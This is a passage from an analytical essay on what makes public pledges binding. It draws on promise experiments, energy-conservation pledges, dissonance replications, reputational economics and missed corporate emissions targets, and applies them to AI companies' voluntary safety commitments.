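A third possibility is guilt about other people's expectations. People may dislike disappointing someone they know is relying on their promise, even if that person will never learn who was to blame.

Self-consistency and guilt belong in C, but the wish to appear consistent mostly doesn't. A person who keeps a pledge to look reliable is anticipating an audience's reaction, which the other terms of the binding condition already cover. Counting it twice would overstate the strength of pledges.

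### Promises between strangers

Economists have separated some of these motives by offering people more money if they broke their promises. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg used a game with two anonymous players. Player A could take a safe $5, which also gave B $5, or let B decide. B could then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or had rolled the die and been unlucky.

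Without messages, 44% of the Bs chose to roll. When B could send A a message before the game, 67% rolled, and many of the messages contained a promise to do so. Rolling cost B $4, and B would never meet A or suffer any penalty for refusing. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the result to guilt, arguing that a promise raises A's hopes and B doesn't want to disappoint them.

The same result would appear if people simply disliked breaking their word, whatever anyone expected. Christoph Vanberg tested this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). Players first exchanged messages in pairs and often promised each other that they would roll. Half of the players who had to decide then got a new partner. These players knew about the swap and could read what somebody else had promised their new partner, who was unaware of the swap and still expected the promise to be kept.

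Deciders rolled about 73% of the time when they had made the promise themselves, but only about 54% of the time when somebody else had made it. Guilt about expectations alone would not produce this difference, so people seem to care about keeping their own word, separately from what the other person expects.

In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how confidently the recipient of a promise could expect it to be kept. People were more likely to keep their promise when the recipient's expectations were higher. Ederer and Stremitzer suggested that people feel guilty about disappointing others mainly when their own promise raised the expectation.

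These games are the clearest evidence that C is greater than zero, because the players could expect no punishment. They also suggest that C is modest for many people. About a quarter of Vanberg's deciders broke a promise they had made minutes earlier, for a gain of a few euros. An executive deciding whether to delay a product faces a much larger temptation, and nobody knows how much the discomfort of breaking a promise grows with the stakes.

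### Public and private pledges to save energy

*Commitment and Voluntary Energy Conservation* (Pallak and Cummings, 1976) is the best-known evidence from outside the laboratory. Pallak and Cummings asked homeowners in interviews to try to use less energy. Some expected to be publicly named as having agreed, while others expected to remain anonymous. Over the next month, metered energy use rose more slowly among homeowners who expected to be named than among those who had agreed privately or had not been interviewed. This held for gas in one experiment and electricity in another.

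A longer study, *Commitment and Energy Conservation* (Pallak, Cook and Sullivan, 1980), randomly assigned 212 homeowners to a public pledge, a private pledge or no treatment. Pallak and colleagues visited homeowners in both pledge groups for about 20 minutes and told them how to save energy, so the advice alone can't explain any difference between those two groups. The public group again did better than the other two, and the effect persisted.

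Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* gives figures for one group of Iowa households from this research. They used 12.2% less gas in the month when they expected a newspaper to print their names. After the researchers wrote to say there would be no publicity, the households saved even more, 15.5%, over the rest of the winter.

Cialdini concluded that the households had come to think of themselves as people who conserve energy, and that losing the publicity let them take full credit for it. Publicity would then have created a large C. But the households could also have kept saving because of habits formed during the month, or because they had already sealed their windows, and neither requires a continuing commitment. Private pledges also worked less well, though they should have been nearly as effective if people mainly wanted to be consistent in their own eyes. The prospect of being named therefore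 seems to have started the savings, but it is unclear what sustained them.

Other research suggested that public commitment works in many settings. *Patient Commitment to Health (PACT-Health) in the Heart Failure Population*, a study of health coaching, lists experiments in which public commitments increased recycling, charitable donations and the reuse of hotel towels, and reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. The antibiotic commitment is the closest to a red line, because the doctor promises to withhold something that patients may ask for.

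In 2013, Anne Marike Lokhorst and co-authors combined the environmental experiments in a meta-analysis. According to *Energy Saving in Office Buildings* (Lokhorst, Staats and van Iterson, 2015), it found that commitment is effective across different environmental behaviours, especially when combined with other techniques, such as feedback on how much energy people have been using.

If one group makes a pledge and also receives weekly meter readings, while the control group gets neither, the readings could explain the whole difference in energy use. *Norms, prices, and commitment* (Vesely, Klöckner and colleagues, 2022) identifies this as a common problem in research on energy saving. Their review of field experiments found that the effects of commitment were "essentially zero for the most part".

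The review covers nine individual field experiments on commitment or goal-setting and an earlier meta-analysis. Six of the experiments found no effect. A seventh found an effect that ranged from nothing to a small saving, depending on the treatment, and an eighth found a moderate improvement in self-reported behaviour. The ninth was the office experiment by Lokhorst, Staats and van Iterson. The meta-analysis found no effect for goals people set themselves and a small saving for goals set by someone else.

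Many of these experiments asked people to set goals without publicising them, so the results are stronger evidence against private resolutions than against public pledges. Vesely and colleagues thought public commitments appeared to work better, though they had very little evidence on what makes commitments more or less effective. They cited the 1976 study by Pallak and Cummings and a meta-analysis of goal-setting in other fields.

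More recent direct comparisons are scarce. NAAEE's *Impact of Commitment on Environmental Education Outcomes with Teens* summarises one in which students who signed public commitments saved more water than those who signed private ones or none, but only among students who had also taken part in environmental education. The public pledge may have worked only when students knew about the subject or had classmates who took it seriously.

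Vesely and colleagues also report that commitments work better for people who already have strong personal norms in favour of the behaviour. This raises the same difficulty as the treaties von Stein studied, because the people a pledge affects most may be those who needed it least. However, one experiment suggests the opposite, since it found that a commitment could motivate difficult ways of saving energy but not easy ones.

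### A public pledge that most people refused

The office experiment took place at the city hall in Leiden, the Netherlands, in late 2010. Lokhorst and colleagues divided 146 administrative staff into four groups, mostly by the floor they worked on. They asked one group to commit to saving energy, gave another feedback on its energy use, did both with a third and did neither with the fourth. Anyone who agreed to commit would be named in a list e-mailed to every employee.

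Only 28 of the 92 people asked to make a public commitment agreed. Lokhorst and colleagues had made the commitment public because earlier research suggested that this would strengthen it, but they suspected that the publicity put many people off.

Neither the commitment alone nor the commitment combined with feedback produced the expected savings. Staff improved slightly on several measures, including switching off lights, but so did staff in the control group. In the group with a commitment and no feedback, the average thermostat setting rose from 2.60 to 3.20, out of a maximum of 5. This isn't good evidence that the pledge backfired, because winter was setting in and only 18 people in that group gave usable answers about their thermostats.

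The experiment can't show that pledges have no effect on those who make them, either. Lokhorst and colleagues kept the people who refused in the commitment groups. This was right, because comparing only the volunteers with the control group would have mixed the effect of the pledge with the effect of being the sort of person who volunteers. But it also made any effect of the pledge harder to detect. If the 28 who agreed had each cut their energy use by 10%, the average cut among all 92 would have been about 3%, which a study of this size could easily miss.

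The staff's colleagues were also a weak audience. At the end of the experiment, most staff disagreed that colleagues spoke to them if they wasted energy, and people in offices of one or two reported almost no such pressure. Making a pledge public evidently doesn't create an audience if the people who can see it don't care about the subject. Lokhorst and colleagues also never reminded anyone of the commitment, which they thought was a likely reason for the failure.

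### When an announcement takes the place of the work

*When Intentions Go Public* (Peter Gollwitzer and co-authors, 2009) argues that announcing a goal may even weaken a person's effort to reach it. The paper reports four small experiments on identity goals, meaning goals to become a certain kind of person.

In one experiment, law students wrote down that they intended to make the best use of their opportunities to study law. The experimenter read some students' statements in front of them and left the others unread. The students could then work on difficult legal cases for up to 45 minutes. Among the students who most wanted to become lawyers, those whose statements the experimenter had read stopped sooner. In another experiment, students whose intentions had been noticed felt they were already closer to being lawyers.

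Gollwitzer and co-authors concluded that recognition can substitute for achievement. A student who wants to be a lawyer looks for signs that she is one. Hard work is one such sign, but so is having someone notice her ambition, and after that she needs the work less.

This seems to contradict the Iowa results, but the homeowners had promised a particular action, and their meters would show whether they had done it, while the law students had declared a general ambition and nobody would check their progress. Recognition is most likely to replace effort when people can enjoy it immediately and won't lose it later.

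Howard Klein and colleagues found a more favourable effect in *When Goals Are Known* (2020). People who told their goal to someone they considered higher in status became more committed to it and performed better. The goal concerned performance on a task rather than a person's identity, so this doesn't repeat Gollwitzer's design, but it does count against a general rule that announcing a goal reduces effort. The law student experiments were also small, and small psychology experiments have often failed to replicate.

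The risk in a safety pledge comes from its general statements. A founder who declares that her company puts safety first may be praised for it the same day. A promise to complete a named test before release gives her less satisfaction in advance, and the company still has to run the test.

### Cognitive dissonance after its largest test

Textbooks usually explain self-consistency by cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and they try to remove the discomfort. A person who has freely made a pledge should therefore come to believe in it more, because "I promised this" conflicts with "I don't think it matters". Breaking the pledge later would bring the discomfort back.

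In the standard experiment, researchers ask people to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse, and simply instruct the others to write. Those who felt free have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will change their opinion more.

Decades of experiments supported this prediction, but nearly all were small. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was modeled on a study that had ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations. That is between five and six times the typical effect in social psychology by one estimate, and eight times by another.

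Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They published their plan in advance and assigned people to three groups. Two groups wrote an essay against their own opinion, one with a reminder that they were free to refuse and the other without. A third group wrote a neutral essay. The reminder made no significant difference to how people's opinions changed. But both groups that argued against their own opinion ended up less opposed to the position than the neutral-essay group.

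Critics replied that the comparison had failed because even people in the group without a reminder felt fairly free. That group's average answer to a question about choice was at the middle of the scale. People today may assume they can leave any psychology study, since consent forms tell them so. If both groups felt free, the theory predicts that both would change their opinions, as they did.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accepted that this was possible, but found that nine earlier experiments had reported even higher feelings of choice in the equivalent group, and that researchers had treated those results as support for the theory. Another group of critics reanalysed the data and found that participants who felt freer had changed their opinions more. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people with strong opinions might both feel less free when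 arguing against those opinions and be harder to persuade. If so, the feeling of freedom wouldn't be the cause of the change in opinion.

They don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment. But their result removes much of the support for the idea that a freely made pledge changes its maker's mind more than one made under pressure. If it did, a voluntary safety pledge would have a larger C than the same words written at a government's insistence, but the best available experiment shows no sign of that effect.

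The changes in opinion that did occur are consistent with self-persuasion, since someone who has to think of arguments for a position may find a few of them convincing. Participants may also have reported an opinion that matched their essay because the researchers had just read it. Either way, drafting and defending a pledge might matter more to the people involved than whether they volunteered. The failed replication does not weaken the evidence from the promise games, because players kept their word there at a cost to themselves, and explaining that does not require a theory of attitude change.

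### Standing firm, or explaining the pledge away

A person who has made a public pledge expects to be asked about it. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on how people think when they expect to justify themselves. It found that this expectation can make people think more carefully, but only under certain conditions. It works best when people know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know the audience's view, and if the audience is well informed and cares about how they reached their decision.

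People who expect to justify their views tend to react differently if they have already taken a position. In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on political questions and told some of them that they would have to justify those views to someone else. Among those who were told this, people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and didn't know what the other person believed, considered more sides of the question. Those who wrote down their thoughts afterward mostly produced reasons why they were right and their critics were wrong.

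A public pledge puts its maker in the second situation. People may then keep their pledges because they will think of reasons to stand by them when others call for a retreat. However, the position they defend may differ slightly from the one they announced. An executive who badly wants to release a product she promised to delay may defend her belief that she keeps her promises, rather than the delay itself. The easiest way to keep that belief and release the product is to decide that the promise allows the release.

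Suppose a company has pledged not to release a model until independent experts have tested it. The experts are late, and a competitor has just released a similar model. One executive argues that the company gave its word and must wait. Another argues that a team from a different department counts as independent because it didn't build the model. Both may be sincere, and both are justifying a position the company has already taken. If the second argument wins, C may be close to zero, because no one there feels they have broken a promise. Robert McNamara found Kennedy a similar way out during the Cuban missile crisis.

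The wording of a pledge therefore affects its maker's conscience as well as its audience's judgment. Exact wording makes it harder for the maker to interpret the pledge conveniently without noticing. A similar effect may have helped the students with the erasable pad, since their own handwriting reminded them what they had first thought.

Lerner and Tetlock also found that people who have to justify a past decision may put more resources into a failing course of action. A manager who fought publicly for a safeguard might defend it even after tests showed that it didn't work. A company would come closer to the conditions under which accountability improves thinking if it asked an informed outsider to review the pledge before anyone at the company had argued for keeping or dropping it.

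### From a person to a company

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individuals who made a promise and then decided for themselves whether to keep it. *The Effect of Mild and Strong Public Commitments on Energy Conservation* describes a rare exception, an experiment in Jackson, Michigan, in which researchers asked 23 small commercial and industrial firms to save energy. All the firms received advice and an energy audit, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Newspaper advertisements named the firms in one group as participants in a conservation programme. For a second group, the advertisements also gave the amount of energy each firm had saved. The control group had no advertisements.

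Shippee and Gregory (1982), in *Public Commitment and Energy Conservation*, expected firms to save the most energy when the newspaper printed their results, but concluded that the milder form, which only named the firms, worked better. With about eight firms in each group, one unusual firm could have decided the outcome. The trial also can't measure C, because the advertisements reached the firms' customers, and a manager might have saved energy to please them. It does show that more exposure doesn't reliably strengthen a pledge.

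A company can't feel guilty, so C has to come from the people who make its decisions, and staff turnover can remove it. When a chief executive leaves, customers, employees and regulators still expect the company to keep its promise, but the successor didn't make it. The new partners in Vanberg's experiment are a fair model of this situation. Deciders honoured other people's promises less often than their own, although they knew that the new partner was relying on the promise. An executive may likewise feel free to reconsider predecessors' commitments, as Holden Karnofsky did when he argued for revising Anthropic commitments that he had not made.

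Even when nobody leaves, the person who makes a pledge may not be the one who decides whether to keep it. A safety team might draft the text, a founder might announce it, and a product manager who took no part in either might set the release date two years later. The people who feel most strongly that they promised something may then have no say in the decision.

Loyalty to colleagues can also work against the pledge. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people gave way to a wrong majority twice as often when they thought of themselves as members of a team. *Committed Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments on cheating, found that people behaved slightly more honestly when they had committed themselves to a norm, for example by signing an oath, and slightly less honestly when they felt committed to other individuals. An engineer who personally signed a safety pledge and also wants to help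 her team meet its deadline is subject to both influences.

A company could preserve some of C by asking each new executive to restate the pledge publicly in their own name. Vanberg's result suggests this would bind them more than inheriting a predecessor's pledge. If an executive refused, staff and regulators would at least have early warning that the company might soon abandon the pledge.

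## Companies' reputations as a bond, and what broken corporate pledges have cost

A company may keep a promise to protect its future profits, even if nobody there would feel guilty about breaking it. The profit at stake acts as a reputational bond. Economists have worked out how large that bond has to be to hold a company to its promise, and have tried to measure what companies lose when they break their word.

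### A premium for keeping one's word

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest if no court will enforce its promises. They assumed that managers value only money, not honesty, which sets C to zero.

Firms can cheat when buyers can't check what they are getting. A shopper can't tell whether a shirt's colours will survive the wash, so a firm could charge for good dye and use cheap dye. If competition has pushed the price of a good shirt down to what it costs to make, an honest firm earns nothing extra, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Buyers can work this out, so they will pay only for the quality they can see, and nobody will make the good shirt.

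Klein and Leffler's solution is for buyers to pay a price above cost. Suppose an honest firm earns a premium of 10 a year and discounts future money at 10% a year, so that 11 next year is worth 10 today. A premium that continues forever is worth 10 / 0.10, or 100. If the firm could make a one-time gain of 80 by selling shoddy goods at full price, it would lose more than it gained, so it would keep its word. If it could gain 150, it would cheat, and buyers would have to pay a premium of more than 15 a year to prevent that.

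Raising the price also makes cheating more lucrative, because the firm collects the higher price on its shoddy goods. But a cheating firm collects it only once, while an honest firm collects the premium every year. Klein and Leffler showed that a high enough price will therefore keep the firm honest unless cheating lets it greatly expand its output. At an interest rate of 5%, the extra output would have to be more than 20 times what an honest firm would sell.

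Buyers who understand the arrangement will distrust a competitor's lower price, since a firm that earns no premium has no reason to keep its promise. Rivals compete by spending money on things that would be worthless without customers, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. A firm that earns a premium of 10 a year can afford to spend up to 100 this way. If it spends the full 100, it makes only an ordinary return, but it still loses the 100 if it cheats. Klein and Leffler compare this spending to collateral. It also gives customers a rough idea of how much the firm has at stake.

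The model assumes that every buyer learns of the cheating at once, recognises it as cheating and stops buying, so n, b and w are all 1. If only 60% of buyers ever heard about it, the expected loss in the example would fall from 100 to 60, and a gain of 80 would be worth taking.

A short future also weakens the bond. If the firm's managers privately expect to close the business in five years, the premiums they would forfeit are worth only 38, and it would take 17 years of premiums to outweigh a gain of 80. A firm that badly needs cash may discount the future at 20%, which cuts the value of an endless premium from 100 to 50. If the premium instead grows by 5% a year, it is worth 200, which outweighs even a gain of 150.

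A firm's reputation fails as a bond if everyone knows when the firm will close. The firm will cheat in its last year because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay no premium that year, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The bond can survive if buyers know that the firm will close one day but not when.

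An AI company making this calculation could decide either to keep its pledge or to break it. Fast growth increases the profit it would lose by breaking the pledge, but managers who believe the next two years will decide who leads the industry may care little about what customers think of them in ten years.

### Listing shares abroad as a bond

Investors worry about broken promises as much as customers do, especially in countries where the law protects them poorly and a controlling family can quietly take money out of a company. Many companies from such countries also list their shares in New York. *A Free Pass for Foreign Firms?* (Shnitser, 2010) cites estimates that foreign companies on the major American exchanges were worth 17.5% more than comparable companies not listed there between 1990 and 2001, and 14.3% more between 2002 and 2005. The difference was greater for companies from countries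 with weaker protection for investors.

In 1999, René Stulz and John Coffee each proposed that foreign companies were binding themselves by listing their shares in the United States. Listing there subjects a company's owners to American disclosure rules, oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholder lawsuits. This makes it riskier for them to steal from the company, so investors will pay more for the shares. The legal scholar Edward Rock likened the American rules to a lobster trap, which is easy to enter and hard to leave.

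In *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005), Jordan Siegel tested whether anybody enforced those rules against foreign companies. He found that neither the SEC nor minority shareholders had done so effectively, and that some insiders in Mexico had exploited this with impunity. Other Mexican companies listed their shares in the United States, kept a clean reputation through an economic downturn, and afterwards had privileged long-term access to outside finance. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the success of foreign listings better than law did.

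Coffee had replied to an earlier version that a threat can deter people even if nobody carries it out, and that some private lawsuits took place. Licht, in *Cross-Listing and Corporate Governance* (2003), answered that such deterrence depends on managers overestimating the danger. The many embezzlements Siegel had documented suggested that Mexican managers knew how safe they were. Shnitser later counted SEC cases and also found lighter enforcement against foreign companies than against American ones.

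Siegel's clean companies earned their reward by behaving well during a downturn, when taking the money must have been most tempting, so investors could learn something they could not have learned in a good year. As with the IMF treaty, though, the downturn may only have shown which owners would have stayed honest anyway.

The US Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* provided an unusual test of legal bonding. It stopped investors who had traded a foreign company's shares outside the United States from joining American class actions for fraud. If the threat of those lawsuits had made listed companies more trustworthy, their shares should have lost value when the Court's view became clear. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an event study, which compares how a share price moved around an announcement with how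 it would normally have moved.

Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market drops 1% on the day of the announcement and the shares drop 6.2%, the market's drop accounts for 1.2 percentage points. The remaining 5 points are the abnormal return, which the researcher attributes to the news.

Around the day of the oral argument, Licht and colleagues found abnormal returns that were either positive or too small to distinguish from zero. The companies that escaped the most legal exposure did particularly well. The companies' disclosure did not deteriorate in later years. These results fit Siegel's view that reputation is what holds companies to their commitments, but they don't establish it. The SEC kept its powers after the ruling, and investors may have thought that class actions cost companies more than they were worth. Licht and colleagues add that the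 results also fit theories in which companies list in New York for financial reasons unrelated to bonding.

### Wrongs to customers and wrongs to strangers

Researchers have used event studies to estimate how much misconduct damages a company's reputation. They start with the abnormal fall in the company's value and subtract the fines and compensation it will probably have to pay. If a company worth $10 billion loses 5% and the legal costs come to $100 million, the remaining $400 million is the estimated loss of reputation. Because it is a remainder, this figure also includes the effect of anything else investors learned that day, such as the end of a profitable but illegal line of business.

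Estimates of the reputational cost of fraud are large. In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott concluded that lost reputation made up most of the cost to the firms involved. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that the SEC had pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Because false accounts push up a share price, they had to separate out the part of the later fall that only corrected this. They estimated that for each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar and about $3.08 more when the truth came out. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss and damaged reputation for $2.71.

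These companies had lied to investors, who also set the share price. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo compared different kinds of victim in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). They used penalties announced by Britain's financial regulator, which normally kept its investigations confidential until it reached a decision, so investors learned of the wrongdoing and the fine together. On average, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed misconduct that had harmed customers or investors, not third parties. Licht and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the wider research, with firms suffering only when the misconduct involved important stakeholders such as investors or consumers.

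Klein and Leffler's model may explain this. Customers stop buying from a firm that cheats them so that they won't be cheated again. If a dye works breaks a promise to filter its waste water, its customers still get a good shirt. The people downstream get dirty water, but they can't punish the firm by taking their business away if they never bought its shirts. The bond then depends only on the part of the premium that customers pay to keep the water clean for other people. If that part is 1 out of a premium of 10, the bond is worth 10 instead of 100.

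Many AI safety pledges are meant to protect people other than the developer's customers. An accounting firm that uses an AI model to check invoices gets the same service whether or not the developer has tested that model for help with biological weapons. A breach might even benefit the firm by getting it a better model sooner. On this evidence, a developer could break such a pledge without losing much of the future profit that motivates it to avoid billing errors and outages.

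The comparison is limited because Armour, Mayer and Polo studied fines on financial firms, whereas a company that breaks a public promise also shows that its statements are unreliable, which may worry its customers even if they weren't at risk themselves. Some AI red lines protect customers directly. For example, a promise not to release an agent that exceeds its authority protects them because the agent would be working inside their systems. A company should lose more by breaking that kind of pledge. The penalty for breaking other pledges has to come mainly from people who care about the public for its own sake, or from those with another hold over the company, such as its staff and regulators.

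### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets are the closest large-scale parallel to AI safety pledges. Companies adopt them mostly voluntarily, the benefits go largely to outsiders, and the details are hard to check. Around 60% of the companies in the Forbes 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, had pledged to reach net-zero emissions, according to an October 2025 op-ed published by NewClimate Institute, a research organisation.

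Most of these pledges fall due in 2030 or 2050, but many earlier targets ended in 2020. Jiang, Kim and Lu examined what became of them in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, January 2025), using reports that companies had filed with CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. This left 1,041 companies, responsible for about 5% of the world's annual emissions. The average target was a 24% cut.

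Jiang and colleagues counted a company as having failed if it reported in 2021 that it had missed a target. They counted a target as having disappeared if the company still filed reports with CDP but stopped reporting on that target before 2021 without having met it.

| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 | 88 | 320 |
| Share of the total | 60.8% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
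| Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies whose outcome the media covered | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Most companies therefore met their targets, at least by their own account, and for every company that reported a failure, between three and four stopped reporting. Some accounts of the study combine these last two groups. The NewClimate Institute op-ed, for example, refers to 400 companies that missed or abandoned their targets. That is a fair count of targets that no company reported meeting, but it leaves out why 320 of the companies stopped reporting. Some seem to have replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year, while others seem to have dropped it because they were going to miss it.

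Jiang and colleagues could check some of the disappeared targets against the companies' reported emissions, and found that 63% of those companies would have missed their targets. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

Companies that missed their targets said little about it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies, and 26 of the 78 acknowledged the miss. Only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other 10, readers had to compare the target with the result.

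To look for consequences, they then measured abnormal share returns and trading volume over three days around the release of the CDP data, the publication of the companies' own reports, and any news coverage. They also compared companies that had failed with companies that had succeeded on how other measures changed after the outcomes became available: the tone of environmental news about the company, its environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from two rating agencies, and the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, which they could count only for American firms.

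None of these measures showed a significant penalty for companies that missed their targets, and several narrower tests did not explain why. Investors had not reacted earlier, when progress reports showed companies falling behind. The result was much the same after excluding the industries hit hardest by the pandemic, and among heavily polluting industries, where emissions ought to matter most. In one test, companies that had missed unambitious targets received a lower environmental score from MSCI, one of the two agencies. We would expect that if someone were paying attention, but one such result among so many tests could be chance.

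Announcing the targets had no significant effect on share prices, but it improved the tone of long-term news coverage and both agencies' environmental scores. The media had covered announcements by 89 companies, compared with 51 outcomes. Observers rewarded the announcements, so they hadn't dismissed the targets as cheap talk. Companies got what Jiang and colleagues call a possible "free lunch". In Klein and Leffler's terms, raters and journalists granted the premium at the start and didn't withdraw it when the firm failed to deliver.

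Investors punish companies for missing some targets. Jiang and colleagues cite research linking missed earnings targets to a falling share price, bad press, smaller bonuses and a greater chance that the chief executive will leave. Companies announce their earnings on known dates and under common accounting rules, and analysts publish forecasts to compare them with. Emissions targets had nothing similar in 2020. Shareholders also have money at stake in earnings, so better reporting alone might not produce the same reaction to a missed emissions target.

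### What the missing punishment can rule out

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there was no penalty, or that the study could not detect one. A penalty is harder to detect in share prices when they move a lot for unrelated reasons. Jiang and colleagues show their margins of error only in a chart, but a rough estimate is possible. If three-day abnormal returns typically vary by about 3 percentage points from one company to another, the margin of error on the average for 88 failures would be about 0.6 points in either direction.

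A study of that size could rule out an average loss of 2%, but it could easily miss one of 0.3%. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.3% is $30 million, which might be more than it saved by missing the target. The results therefore show that failure did not bring the sort of collapse that follows accounting fraud, though it may still have cost companies money.

The average could also hide severe punishment of a few companies. Only three of the 88 failures reached the media. If each of those three had lost 5% of its value and the other 85 nothing, the average loss would have been 0.17%, too little for the study to detect.

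Two of the three cases are weak evidence for this. The media named Kraft Heinz and FedEx in headlines about their missed targets. Over the 12 trading days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2% worse, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Share prices often move that much in 12 days for other reasons, so two cases prove little, but they are a reason not to conclude that observers would have forgiven the other 85 if they had known.

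In the binding condition, n was so low that little can be learned from the study about b, w or L. Investors who subscribed to CDP's data could have looked up the failures, so their lack of reaction is somewhat more informative. Either they didn't look or they didn't care much about what they found. The study didn't measure whether companies lost customers or staff, or whether regulators treated them differently.

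The selection effect makes the results still harder to interpret, because a company that expected heavy punishment would have worked harder to meet its target and so would appear among the 633 successes. There is some evidence of this, since companies with more news coverage of their emissions, and companies in countries with a freer press, met their targets more often and let fewer of them disappear. But heavily covered companies differ from others in many ways, and some successful companies may have chosen targets they would have reached anyway.

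All three companies whose failures made the news had admitted them in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues warn that this could punish candid companies more than those that hide a failure. They also found that fewer targets were met and more disappeared in countries that require environmental disclosure. One explanation they suggest is that companies prefer to remove a target when a visible failure would hurt them. This is hard to confirm because countries with such rules differ in other ways, and companies elsewhere may have reported successes less honestly.

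If the explanation is right, campaigners who criticise only missed targets will encourage companies to delete their targets. Someone has to keep a list of what each company promised and ask about each promise when it falls due. Jiang and colleagues propose fixed dates for announcing results, like those for earnings, and monitors who pay particular attention to vanished targets. An AI company's safety framework needs the same treatment, because readers can easily overlook a commitment missing from the latest version of a long document.

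Weak accountability may also encourage less serious promises. Companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records, and Jiang and colleagues suggest these companies may have seen that nobody was punishing failure. But climate targets also became fashionable over the same period, which could have drawn in companies that polluted more, even if they meant what they said.

### Banks that left together

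The 2020 targets mostly disappeared one company at a time, but members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance abandoned a shared commitment in quick succession. Forty-three banks founded the alliance in April 2021 with United Nations support. Members pledged to bring the emissions they financed through loans and investments to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets. The alliance eventually had more than 100 members.

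Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December 2024. JPMorgan Chase withdrew on 7 January 2025, the last of the six largest American banks to leave. Several Canadian banks left later that month, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed in July and August. On 3 October 2025, after its remaining members voted, the alliance announced that it was ceasing operations.

Staying in the alliance had become risky for the American banks. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general had demanded documents from the six banks about their part in it, and Donald Trump, who opposed such climate policies, won the presidential election a month before Goldman Sachs left. Campaigners criticised the departures, but politicians hostile to the pledge could open investigations and withdraw public business. An audience hostile to a pledge adds to G, because a company gains that audience's goodwill by abandoning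 the pledge.

The banks also had an answer to the charge that they had broken their word. They generally said that they would keep pursuing their own climate goals and that leaving the alliance changed only their membership. A critic would have had to follow each bank's lending for years to show otherwise. Having such an answer lowers b, much as OpenAI's clause about competitors does.

Each departure made the next one easier to defend. In August 2025, Barclays explained that the alliance no longer had enough members to support its work because most of the global banks had left. That explanation was reasonable by then, but Goldman Sachs could not have given it the previous December. The first banks must have left because of political pressure or their own doubts about the pledge.

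Not every bank that left the alliance kept its own pledge. Wells Fargo withdrew in December 2024, and in February 2025 it dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050 and its interim targets for 2030.

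## Scorecards of AI companies' safety pledges, and laws that enforce them

Few outsiders noticed when companies missed their 2020 emissions targets, even though investors could look up the results in a database. AI safety pledges are even harder for outsiders to track, because many of them concern tests and security inside the companies, often for models that nobody else can use yet. If nobody outside the company notices a breach, the only consequence is how the company's own people feel about it.

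*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, using three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can see what an organisation did, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. These correspond roughly to noticing (n), judging (b) and punishing (w and L) in the binding condition. Rost thinks American regulation of medical devices meets all three, because the regulator reviews devices before sale, keeps a public record of faults and can order recalls. He calls the AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six, though these are one analyst's ratings.

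### Three collective pledges

AI companies have made three prominent sets of safety promises together, each at a government's request or with its backing.

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promises | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024 | Test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft, share safety information and report publicly on what they can do | Published reports and rewards for finding flaws, but not internal security or private exchanges |
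| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | Publish a safety framework, and hold back models whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce | Whether the framework exists, but seldom whether the safeguards are sufficient |
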